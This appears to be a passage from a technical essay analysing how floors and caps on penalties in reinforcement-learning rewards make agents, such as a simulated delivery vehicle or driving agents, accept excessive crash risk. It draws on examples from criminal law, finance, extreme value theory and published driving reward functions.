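The same problem arises in criminal law, where economists call the solution marginal deterrence. A worse crime should carry a heavier penalty, so that an offender always has something to lose by going further. Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that if minor assault and murder are both punished by execution, someone who has committed the assault has no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler concluded that expected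 penalties should rise with the gains from an offence, so that a larger crime is never more profitable than a smaller one.

California's Three Strikes law, which imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders for a wide range of crimes, is a real-world test. *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) models both whether people commit a crime and how serious a crime they choose. Raising the penalty for lesser crimes towards the penalty for violent ones should reduce the number of offenders but increase the share who commit violent crimes.

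To measure this, Iyengar compared offenders who had committed the same crimes in different orders, which determined whether the law applied to them. Participation in crime fell by 20% among those facing a second strike and by 28% among those facing a third. In the third-strike group, the probability of committing violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points. Similarly, an agent given a fixed penalty for failure would probably fail less often, but a larger share of its failures would be severe.

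Other research mostly agrees. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, conclude that such laws probably increase homicides, because a few offenders who fear the longer sentence kill their victims. Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, find that steeper penalties go together with less severe crimes across US states, although this is a correlation. However, Iyengar cites a 2007 study by Helland and Tabarrok that found the deterrent effect of Three Strikes was concentrated among violent offenders.

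The comparison with criminals has limits. A thief gains more from a larger theft, but an agent gains from a harder impact only indirectly, for example if its reward penalizes braking or favors speed. Most people also have reasons not to kill besides the legal punishment, while an agent that learns only from its reward has no such reasons unless the reward supplies them.

### Limits on the probability of loss

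A designer can also limit how often failures happen. Suppose a delivery route has two hazards, each causing an accident on 1% of trips. One is a tight parking space that leads to scrapes, and avoiding it reduces the reward by 0.1 per trip. The other is a motorway junction that leads to fatal crashes, and avoiding it reduces the reward by 0.3. If the limit is one accident per 100 trips, the policy that complies with the least loss of reward avoids the parking space and keeps using the junction.

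Basak and Shapiro found the same pattern in finance. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) models an investor who must keep the probability of ending below a certain level of wealth to at most $\alpha$. The best strategy divides market states into three groups. In good states, the investor behaves like one with no limit. In moderately bad states, the investor buys enough protection to end exactly at the required level. In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly $\alpha$, the investor buys no protection, because those states are the most expensive to insure and the limit does not depend on how much is lost in them.

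Paying for protection in the middle group leaves less wealth for the others, so when a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. Basak and Shapiro prove that, for a standard family of preferences and market conditions, expected losses in the worst states are at least as high as without the limit. This holds even though the investor still cares about the size of losses, whereas an agent whose reward has a floor has no reason to limit losses beyond that floor.

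Later work qualifies the result. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allow for sudden price jumps and find that these push the investor towards insuring against all losses, which eases the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg model whole markets and find that investors with such limits tend to make prices less volatile, as regulators intend, but in some cases make extreme losses more likely.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. The investor then buys some protection in the worst states too, and ends up with more wealth there than an investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro estimate that expected losses under a probability limit may be several times larger. But this remedy depends on an accurate record of each loss. If an agent's reward gives every failure the same value, the expected loss is a constant multiplied by the probability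 of failure, so limiting one is the same as limiting the other.

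## How much risk the agent accepts

A floor can make an agent prefer the more dangerous of two ways to drive. It also affects whether the agent drives at all. An agent that can stay parked will do so only if the probability of an accident is above some threshold, and a floor raises that threshold.

### The indifference probability

Suppose again that parking earns 0, a completed trip earns $g$ and a failed trip earns $-C$. If a trip fails with probability $p$, driving earns $(1-p)g-pC$ on average. This is zero when $p$ equals

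$$p^{*}=\frac{g}{g+C}.$$

This value is the indifference probability, at which the agent values driving and parking equally. The agent drives when the probability is lower and parks when it is higher.

With $g=1$ and a floor of −10, the indifference probability is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If every failure is a fatal crash with a true loss of 10,000, the indifference probability without the floor would be 1 in 10,001, or 0.01%. The floor therefore makes the agent accept about 909 times as much risk of a fatal crash as it should. At a 9.1% risk, the vehicle's expected proxy reward is zero, but its expected true value is about −908 per trip.

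CVaR makes the agent more cautious. For $p$ below $\alpha$, setting the earlier formula for CVaR with a floor to zero gives

$$p^{*}_{\alpha}=\frac{\alpha g}{g+C}.$$

At $\alpha=5\%$ this is 0.45%, which is still about 45 times the risk that the true values justify for a risk-neutral agent. A designer who chose CVaR presumably wanted more caution than risk neutrality. Under the true CVaR at 5%, the agent would accept a fatal crash on only 0.0005% of trips, so the floor again raises the accepted risk by a factor of 909. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't change this factor, because $\alpha$ cancels out of the ratio.

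### Lowering α to make up for severity

A designer who is content with the risk-neutral standard could still try to reach it by lowering $\alpha$ and leaving the reward alone. For accidents with a true loss of $L$, the required risk level is

$$\alpha=\frac{g+C}{g+L}.$$

For fatal crashes this is 11/10,001, or about 0.0011. The agent then correctly parks whenever the chance of a fatal crash exceeds 0.01%. But it also parks whenever the chance of a scrape exceeds 0.01%, although under the true values driving is worthwhile even if up to 9.1% of trips end in a scrape. The agent would therefore choose parking over the policy with 1,000 scrapes and one fatal crash in 100,000 trips, even though that policy is worth 0.79 per trip on average.

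The same formula shows what a given $\alpha$ amounts to. An agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% treats every accident as a risk-neutral agent would treat a loss of 219. It is too timid about anything milder and too bold about anything worse:

| True loss of the accident | Acceptable probability by true average | Proxy average | Proxy CVaR at 5% | α that would match the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
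| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 0.45% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9.1% | 0.45% | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.45% | 0.0011 |

If the designer knew the mix of accidents in advance, they could choose an $\alpha$ that matched the average loss. This $\alpha$ would be about 0.52 for the vehicle with good brakes and about 0.10 for the one with worn brakes so, as with a constant penalty, no single value is right for both.

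A very small $\alpha$ also makes training harder. At $\alpha = 0.0011$, the standard method learns from only about one episode in 900. An agent that initially fails on 5% of its trips gains nothing by cutting that to 1%, because failures still make up the whole tail. Lowering $\alpha$ gradually would help, but the finished agent would still avoid any risk of a scrape.

### Risk tolerance in published driving rewards

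Knox and colleagues calculated indifference probabilities for real reward functions in their survey of research on autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers described its task completely. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten, which left nine for the calculation.

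For each reward function they estimated the undiscounted returns of their three test drives: $G_{\text{succ}}$ for success, $G_{\text{crash}}$ for the crash halfway and $G_{\text{idle}}$ for staying parked. Parking does not always earn 0 in these papers, so the acceptable probability of a crash becomes

$$p^{*}=\frac{G_{\text{succ}}-G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{succ}}-G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

They then converted this into the distance a car would drive per collision. When a paper left out details such as the route length, they had to assume them, so the figures are rough. The table shows six of the nine.

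| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA simulator paper | 0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 100 for a vehicle or pedestrian, 50 for other objects | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection with blocked views | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
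| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the last task the paper prints a crash return of −515.71. That appears to be a slip, since both the reward formula and the published indifference point correspond to −2,342.)

In the first four rows, and in seven of the nine reward functions overall, the crash scores higher than parking because the car collects so much reward for speed or distance on the way. These reward functions have no indifference point, since driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash. In the first row, the penalty for a total wreck equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

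The other two have an indifference point. At the intersection, the agent would accept a 16.5% chance of a crash per trip, or one crash every 110 metres. In the crowd, it would accept 3.8%, or one crash per kilometre. The crowd-driving reward is the strictest of the nine, yet an agent maximising it would still accept crashing 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for their age group by 37.

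This is strong evidence that crash penalties were too small compared with the other rewards. It is weaker evidence about whether the rewards distinguish one crash from another, because distance per collision counts all collisions alike. A designer could pass the drunk-driver test at the intersection by raising the penalty from 10 to about 180,000, but the same penalty would then apply to a dented bumper.

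The penalties themselves are better evidence of compression. Several are constants, and the one in the second row is the same for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, at any speed. The first row's penalty varies with the damage, but on too small a scale to make a difference. Only the crowd-driving penalty rises steeply with speed. Its 3.8% acceptable chance of a crash is for a collision at 1.35 metres per second, the average speed in that task. At 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, it would be 0.09%. An indifference probability should fall like this as the outcome gets worse.

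### The worry that large penalties freeze learning

One objection to stricter rewards is that they could stop an agent from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so with a realistic crash penalty, staying parked might be the best policy at the agent's current skill level. The agent would then stay parked and never improve.

Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously but think designers can get around it. The agent could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Or the designer could set the true penalty first, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to its full value as the agent improves. Knox and colleagues also point out that the objection does not justify any particular small penalty, because the penalty an agent can tolerate depends on how well it currently drives, and the standard for an acceptable car should not depend on that. Their reply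 is reasonable, but they did not test either method.

Later experiments with agents that barely move are less relevant than they look. In *DriveMind* (2025) and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), agents learned to stand nearly still when their reward was just a penalty for collisions. *DriveMind* attributes this to the lack of any reward for progress. The size of the penalty could not have mattered, since never moving is the best policy whether the penalty for a crash is 1 or 1,000. *DriveMind* does give the objection some support, as it found that another reward function often led to overly conservative driving because large safety penalties dominated the reward.

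A larger penalty doesn't reliably produce caution either. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that learned to steer past pillars and were penalized 0.2 for each time step they touched one. Raising the penalty to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each value, made the agents keep somewhat more distance from the pillars, but not reliably. Adding a reward term based on a potential field around the pillars produced a safety margin in every run.

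### Newer reward functions

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) cite a dozen works that use the simplest safety term they found, a fixed penalty for any collision. They object that it penalizes a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting pedestrians at high speed. Some papers vary the penalty with the type of road user, the damage or the speed at impact, and Abouelazm and colleagues recommend taking severity into account. They did not calculate indifference points, and the only method they found for validating reward functions was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

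Newer reward functions still differ in whether the collision penalty depends on severity. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most frequently used reward terms. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns a return of −5 to a 3.2-second stretch of driving if the car hits anything or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area. *CRAFT* (2026) uses a penalty that grows with the speed of the first impact.

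*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle, and a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Counting only these terminal rewards, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the chance of hitting a vehicle is below 71%, or the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5%. The larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian therefore lowers the acceptable risk by only about nine percentage points.

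Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars that learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each waypoint earns 0.25, and a collision with another vehicle at $v$ metres per second costs

$$C_{\text{collision}}\,(1+0.1v),$$

where $C_{\text{collision}}$ varies between 0 and 1 to produce a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. Even at the maximum, a collision at 20 metres per second costs less than three times as much as one at 1 metre per second, although the car has 400 times the kinetic energy. A collision at 10 metres per second costs 2, the reward for eight waypoints. Leaving aside discounting and some smaller terms, driving is therefore as good as parking if the car has such a crash about every 40 seconds.

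Yet the trained cars drive far better than that. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of the earlier system Gigaflow, whose cars reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in vehicles meant for testing other cars in simulation. Their reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and the drive continues after a crash. A vehicle that crashes once and then arrives therefore earns 0.25, more than it would by staying put. But across 10,000 new traffic scenes, an average of only 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided, and 99.8% reached their goals.

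The indifference probability is the crash risk above which the reward favors parking over driving. An agent that can drive more safely than that has reason to do so, because arriving without a crash earns more reward. A low penalty therefore does little harm when the agent can easily drive safely. It starts to matter on an icy road or in an unfamiliar town, where the agent cannot drive safely and the right decision may be to stay parked.

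### Losses cut off when the episode ends

A floor can appear even if the designer writes the full loss into the reward function. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have a budget, such as money or a customer's patience. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. When it reaches zero the agent has to stop, and it never experiences the rest of the loss. With a budget of $b$, an outcome with reward $R$ therefore counts as

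$$\max(-b,R).$$

The end of the episode creates a floor at $-b$. Researchers call this setting a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards.

Their main example is an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a user. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. If the user's accumulated satisfaction falls to zero, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, which is always neutral, or give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied. It can also give an extreme, deeply detailed answer, which satisfies 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the user very dissatisfied. With one round left and a budget of 10, both kinds of failure count as −10:

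| Action | True average reward | Average with losses cut off at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best by the true values, but the assistant gives the extreme one. In the last round it does so at any budget below 50. The cut-off gives the two bad outcomes the same value, so the assistant picks the answer that fails less often.

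Here the floor moves. In the last round, the indifference probability for a gamble that could wipe out the budget is $g/(g+b)$. If $g$ is 1, that is 9.1% with a budget of 10 and 50% with a budget of 1, so the agent becomes more reckless as it gets closer to ruin. Earlier on, ruin would also cost the agent its future rewards. If those are worth $V$ whenever it survives, the indifference probability falls to

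$$\frac{g}{g+b+V}.$$

With a budget of 10 and future rewards worth 90, this is about 1%. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. A small budget makes the agent seek risk when little time remains and avoid it when the horizon is long. With a large enough budget, the agent maximizes its average reward. The agent's caution depends only on what it stands to lose itself, though it can look like concern about harm.

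A larger penalty for the worst outcome therefore achieves nothing. If a very dissatisfied user counted as −1,000,000 instead of −100, the assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it does work to raise the reward for the outcomes of a safe alternative, such as asking for more detail in this example. They can guarantee this only if the safe action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one, since the extra reward would otherwise make both more attractive. Their theory also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so it describes what a capable agent has reason to do rather than what a half-trained one will do.

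### Limited liability

Economists have long studied the same incentive in people and companies. The owners of a limited-liability company can lose only what they put into it. Suppose a company with 10 million dollars risks an accident that would do a billion dollars of damage. The company would lose at most its 10 million, and the victims would bear the rest. A precaution costing 200,000 dollars would reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point. That would prevent 10 million dollars of damage on average but save the company only 100,000, so the company skips the precaution.

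In *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks*, Barik and Chakrabarty (2025) conclude that a bank with limited liability holds fewer risky assets, contrary to models in which limited liability encourages risk. But this result seems to come from an approximation. The bank's payoff is $\max(F,X)$, where $X$ is its wealth and $F$ the level at which it goes bankrupt. To make the model solvable, they replace this payoff with a power of $X$ ($X^{0.18}$ in their numerical example, where $F=0.75$). The original payoff is convex, so gambling near bankruptcy raises the average payoff, but the replacement is concave, so gambling lowers it. With the original formula, an even gamble between a wealth of 0.5 and 1 has an average payoff of 0.875, compared with 0.75 for a certain wealth of 0.75. With the replacement, the certain wealth has a higher payoff than the gamble does on average.

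A limit on VaR or expected shortfall (CVaR) at the end of the trading period does not restrain traders with limited liability who do not care about large losses. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) describes an earlier result by Armstrong and Brigo that these traders can achieve the same expected utility with the limit as without it. Limiting the expected size of losses did work for Basak and Shapiro's investor, who still cared about large losses.

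The result covers traders whose utility is concave for gains and convex for losses, and whose dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss. Suppose a trader's dislike of a loss is the square root of its size in dollars. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1 million dollars and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100 million both carry an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. If the trader neither gains nor loses in the rest of the tail, both use up the same amount of an expected-shortfall limit. But the trader's expected dislike is 1 for the first and only 0.1 for the second. The trader can therefore comply with the limit by making losses rarer and larger. Armstrong and Brigo construct positions that earn a little nearly all the time and lose an enormous amount very rarely, and show that these can satisfy any expected-shortfall limit.

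A reward with a floor meets these conditions because it is linear down to $-C$ and flat below. So even a CVaR limit calculated accurately from true losses may fail to restrain an agent whose own reward stops falling at $-C$. How badly it fails depends on the agent's options. The theorem assumes a market in which a trader can construct any pattern of gains and losses, whereas a delivery vehicle has only a few possible roads and speeds.

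Armstrong and colleagues find that a limit works better if the risk manager checks it throughout the trading period. At each moment, the manager estimates the possible losses over a short window, assuming the trader's position stays the same. If the limit is strict enough compared with the asset's expected return and volatility, it caps the size of the position, and the trader can no longer reach the utility they would have without a limit. The cap holds for traders who can only buy and sell the underlying asset. Those who can also trade derivatives may still escape an expected-shortfall limit by repeatedly renewing options with a tiny chance of a huge loss, because each option passes the check.

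## Reasons for bounding penalties, and how far they reach

Designers have good reasons to bound penalties. A bound can keep learning stable, make risk estimates less erratic, and prevent far-fetched disasters from determining every decision. But these reasons support different bounds in different parts of the system, and none of them justifies a floor of −10 for the delivery vehicle.

### Learning from rare, huge penalties

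A critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between the predicted return and the actual one. Squaring gives extreme returns a lot of influence. If a critic predicts the true average of 0.79 for each of the 100,000 trips in the earlier example, the one fatal crash accounts for 99.9% of the total squared error.

Suppose the critic moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new return. A fatal crash lowers the estimate for driving from 0.79 to about −99. Even if every later trip succeeds, the estimate takes about 460 trips to rise back above zero, the value of parking. With the floor, the crash lowers the estimate only to 0.68.

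Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, measured this effect in simulated robots that have to reach a target position and stay there. The reward includes a bounded term for closeness to the target and a penalty proportional to squared velocity. For two robots, they compared the full penalty with a version that caps squared velocity at 4, keeping the rest of the reward the same. Pendubot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing up and balance, and Franka is a seven-joint arm that has to reach a given pose.

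| Robot | Velocity penalty | Longest stay at the target | Size of the lowest return target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 s | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot | Full | 0.018 s | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped | 5.72 s | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka | None | 14.58 s | 69 | 0.5 |
| Franka | Full | 0.008 s | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Franka | Capped | 9.46 s | 187 | 149 |

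(A return target is the number the critic learns to predict. Each row describes a single training run, but the cap also improved performance substantially in a comparison with five runs per setting.)

For Pendubot, the cap cut the critic's error by a factor of about 25,000, which is good evidence that rare, extreme penalties can make a critic much less accurate. But the critic's error may not have been the only reason the robots failed under the full penalty. Zhang and colleagues also computed Pendubot's movements with a numerical optimiser that has no critic, and a large velocity penalty ruined the balancing there too, because swinging up at all incurs a large penalty. With the cap, additional speed beyond the limit adds no penalty, so the cap changes which behaviour is best as well as how easily the agent learns it.

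The bigger problem with applying this result to disasters is that the velocity penalty was a regulariser, a term that designers add to make behaviour smoother or learning easier, rather than a measure of harm. Both robots did best without it. Across all seven tasks in the study, agents trained with no velocity penalty reached the target at a low enough speed in 87% to 100% of attempts. A robot can stay at the target only if it brakes, so the reward for position already teaches it to brake. Designers lose little by capping a term that the task does not need. A crash penalty is different, because nothing else in the delivery vehicle's reward distinguishes a fatal crash from an unfinished trip.

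One of the experiments comes closer to that situation. In a second version of the Franka task, the reward specified the position and orientation of the arm's tip but not the posture of its joints. Without a velocity penalty, the arm reached the right pose and then kept drifting, since drifting did not lower its reward. A velocity penalty with a weight of just 0.001 fixed this, and the arm stayed at the target for 15.1 seconds on average. Here the penalty supplied information that the rest of the reward lacked, so the designer could not drop it.

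The learning argument is about the size of the critic's updates. Designers can limit these inside the critic, for example by adaptively normalising its targets, and leave the penalties in the reward at full size.

### Estimating the average of a heavy tail

Another reason to bound losses is to get a steadier estimate of CVaR. When the distribution of losses has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger, CVaR depends on a few enormous values that a sample may miss. Truncation, which replaces every loss above some level $B$ with $B$, reduces this dependence but makes the estimate too low.

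*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) works out how to make this trade. It assumes that the average of $\ell^{1+\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the loss, is at most $M$ for some $\lambda \in (0, 1]$. Smaller values of $\lambda$ allow heavier tails, and when $\lambda$ is below 1, the loss can have infinite variance.

Under this assumption, a loss exceeds any level $t$ with probability at most $M/t^{1+\lambda}$. Adding this up over all levels above $B$ shows that truncation lowers the average loss by at most $M/(\lambda B^{\lambda})$. CVaR can magnify this by up to $1/\alpha$, so its bias is at most

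$$\frac{M}{\alpha\lambda B^{\lambda}}.$$

Raising $B$ reduces this bias but lets in more noise. With $n$ samples, the noise has one part proportional to $\sqrt{MB^{1-\lambda}/n}$ and another proportional to $B/n$. The best balance is

$$B=(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

Suppose a designer now picks the policy with the lowest truncated CVaR in the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true CVaR exceeds that of the best available policy by no more than

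$$\frac{4}{\alpha}\,\mathfrak{R}_n+\frac{k}{\alpha}\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}+\frac{2}{3}\ln(1/\delta).$$

The first term accounts for choosing among many policies. $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the set of candidate policies could fit pure noise. The second term accounts for the heavy tail.

The right $B$ therefore depends on the number of samples, the size of the losses and the heaviness of the tail, and it grows without limit as data accumulate. In the delivery example, if a completed trip counts as no loss, $M$ is 1,001 for $\lambda=1$. The formula then gives a $B$ of about 32 for a single trip, 1,000 for 1,000 trips and 10,005 for 100,000 trips. The last value is just above the loss from a fatal crash, so the method truncates nothing at that sample size. A fixed cutoff of 10 is too low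 at every sample size, and however much data is collected, it gives a CVaR of about 5 instead of 10 at $\alpha=0.02$.

Estimating CVaR is difficult. With 100,000 trips, $\alpha=0.02$ and $\delta=5\%$, the second term of the guarantee alone is about 39, nearly four times the CVaR being estimated. Halving that term takes four times as many trips if $\lambda=1$ and eight times as many if $\lambda=0.5$. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can shrink the error at a faster rate without stronger assumptions. They also construct cases in which changing one observation can reverse which of two options has the lower estimated CVaR, even though one option is actually clearly better. However, minimising the untruncated CVaR achieves essentially the same rate as truncation. Truncation adds stability when a sample contains an extreme value.

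*Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) points out that a truncated average is also not entirely data-driven, because someone has to provide the constants that describe the tail. A designer therefore has to know roughly how severe the worst losses are before deciding where to cut. If the recorded losses were already capped, that information is lost. With every loss capped at 10, $M$ appears to be about 1 instead of 1,001, and a hard estimation problem looks easy.

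The case for cutting extreme losses is strongest when they are mistakes, such as readings from a faulty sensor. *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) studies a version of CVaR that discards the largest losses and averages the next-largest ones. For a class of regression models, it proves that the estimates are robust if and only if the method discards the largest losses, where robust means that a small change in the distribution behind the data changes the estimate only slightly.

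That requirement makes sense for faulty data. But turning one scrape in 100,000 trips into a fatal crash is also a small change by this standard, because it moves only 0.001% of the probability. An estimator that is insensitive to rare errors is therefore insensitive to rare disasters too. To remove only the errors, designers have to investigate the extreme cases one by one.

### Fitting the tail instead of cutting it

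Extreme value theory offers a way to steady the estimate without a cut. The curve that Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit to losses above a threshold $u$ is a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, with larger $\xi$ meaning a heavier tail. If a share $p_u$ of losses exceeds the threshold, CVaR is approximately

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{(p_u/\alpha)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right].$$

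The threshold can lie well below the tail that CVaR averages over, so many moderately bad outcomes help to estimate the very worst ones. In the experiments, the candidate thresholds ranged from the 80th to the 99th percentile, while $\alpha$ was 0.001, which means that CVaR averaged over the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

They tested this on two networks that hedge a call option, a contract that pays out if an asset's price ends above a set level. The price occasionally jumped, causing rare but large payouts. The networks had the same design and training data, but one learned from the raw average of the worst losses and the other from the fitted curve.

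On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the network trained on raw averages and the one trained on the fitted curve performed almost identically, both with a mean hedging error of −1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of payouts, the mean error was 17.49 for the raw-average network and 10.03 for the fitted-curve network, and the largest errors were 114.27 and 84.36. The fitted-curve network still performed better on extreme paths when the number of training paths varied between 50,000 and 400,000.

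This is encouraging evidence about behaviour in extreme markets, but not about overall risk. In a separate comparison with four runs of each method, both reached about the same CVaR on ordinary paths, although the fitted curve did so faster.

The method only works if the losses still differ in size. It estimates the shape from the mean $\bar{Y}$ and the variance $S^2$ of the amounts above the threshold:

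$$\hat{\xi}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\bar{Y}^2}{S^2}\right).$$

If a scrape and a fatal crash both count as 10, every excess is the same, so $S^2$ is zero and the formula breaks down. A saturating cost causes a less obvious failure because it bunches losses just below a maximum. Their variance is then small compared with their mean, so $\hat{\xi}$ comes out negative. The algorithm then sets it to zero, which treats the tail as light however heavy it really is.

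Even with uncompressed losses, the extrapolation has limits. The algorithm keeps $\hat{\xi}$ below 0.5 because its formula requires a finite variance. Suppose the threshold marks the worst 1% of losses and $\alpha$ is 0.001. For a given $\sigma$, the tail average lies about 4 times $\sigma$ above the threshold if $\xi=0.1$, 11 times if $\xi=0.5$, and 87 times if $\xi=0.9$. If the true $\xi$ is 0.9, the limit on $\hat{\xi}$ could therefore understate the tail average's distance above the threshold by a factor of about eight. A curve fitted mostly to scrapes also can't reliably predict fatal crashes unless the same process produces both.

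### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The argument from values would apply even to an agent that learned perfectly and knew every probability. If losses have no upper limit, a sufficiently bad outcome can dominate a decision however unlikely it is. *One world versus many* (2009), a critique of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, gives an example in which a bet with small stakes also includes an outcome with a utility of $-10^{30}$ and a weight of $10^{-25}$, where weights play the role of probabilities. That outcome contributes −100,000 to the average, which outweighs everything else in the bet. The average may not even exist. If losses of $3^n$ have probabilities of $2^{-n}$ for every large whole number $n$, each term in the average is 1.5 times the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

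Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies how it arises when people are unsure which moral theory is right. A method for weighing moral theories is fanatical if a theory that a person thinks is unlikely can determine the choice. The method is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if this can happen no matter how unlikely the theory is.

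A bound on utility removes the problem, since a small enough probability multiplied by a bounded loss is always negligible. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* cites an argument by Aumann that utilities should be bounded. The argument starts from the St Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game whose expected payout is infinite although nobody would pay much to play it. The paper also distinguishes unbounded utilities from infinite ones, since a scale can assign an infinite value to one outcome and have no value beyond it. Making a fatal crash infinitely bad would not help the delivery vehicle, because in ordinary arithmetic every policy with any chance of a crash would have an average of minus infinity, and the agent could not tell a reckless policy from a careful one.

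Vast losses can dominate even without such contrived numbers. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption society should give up now to have a little more in the future. The answer depends on marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. Marginal utility rises steeply as people get poorer.

Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, but economists have to estimate its width from a finite record. Allowing for their uncertainty about the width turns the bell curve into a distribution with much fatter tails. The probability of larger and larger collapses in consumption then falls only polynomially, while marginal utility rises exponentially, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Weitzman calls the general result the dismal theorem. No finite record, however long, removes the problem.

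Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value society places on its own survival. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, valuing survival at 100 times consumption per person puts the minimum at 1% of today's consumption, where marginal utility is 10,000 times today's level. Valuing it at 1,000 times puts the minimum at 0.1%, where marginal utility is a million times today's level. A tenfold disagreement about the value of survival therefore changes the weight of the worst case a hundredfold.

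Weitzman argues that bounds and cut-offs are easy to add but do not solve the underlying problem, because the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets them. Nordhaus (2010) replies that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman accepts one important exception, when prior knowledge limits the total damage.

The delivery vehicle falls under that exception because it can hit only so many people, so its true losses are already finite. An agent that learns only from sampled trips will also almost never experience an event with a probability of $10^{-25}$. The argument from values matters more for agents whose mistakes could spread without a clear limit, and for agents that plan with explicit probabilities of events nobody has seen.

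### Chosen and inherited bounds

For such agents a bound may be right, but the designer must choose how large to make it. With a floor of −10, the delivery vehicle accepts up to a 9.1% chance of any disaster, however large. A designer who wants it to ignore only risks below about one in a billion needs a bound of about a billion.

One function with such a bound is

$$f(\ell)=\frac{\ell}{1+\ell/10^{9}}.$$

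It leaves the scrape at 10 and reduces the fatal crash from 10,000 to 9,999.9. A loss of $10^{30}$ becomes a billion, and at a probability of $10^{-25}$ it adds only $10^{-16}$ to the average loss. The argument from values is therefore compatible with a bound that barely changes the losses assigned to ordinary catastrophes.

Such a bound still has a drawback, because the function flattens near its maximum like any saturating penalty. An agent minimizing the expected penalty would choose an even gamble between losses of 1 billion and 10 billion over a certain loss of 3 billion. A designer who adopts the bound accepts that choice as part of a judgement about value, which they can defend or revise. The judgement concerns losses 100,000 times as large as that of a fatal crash.

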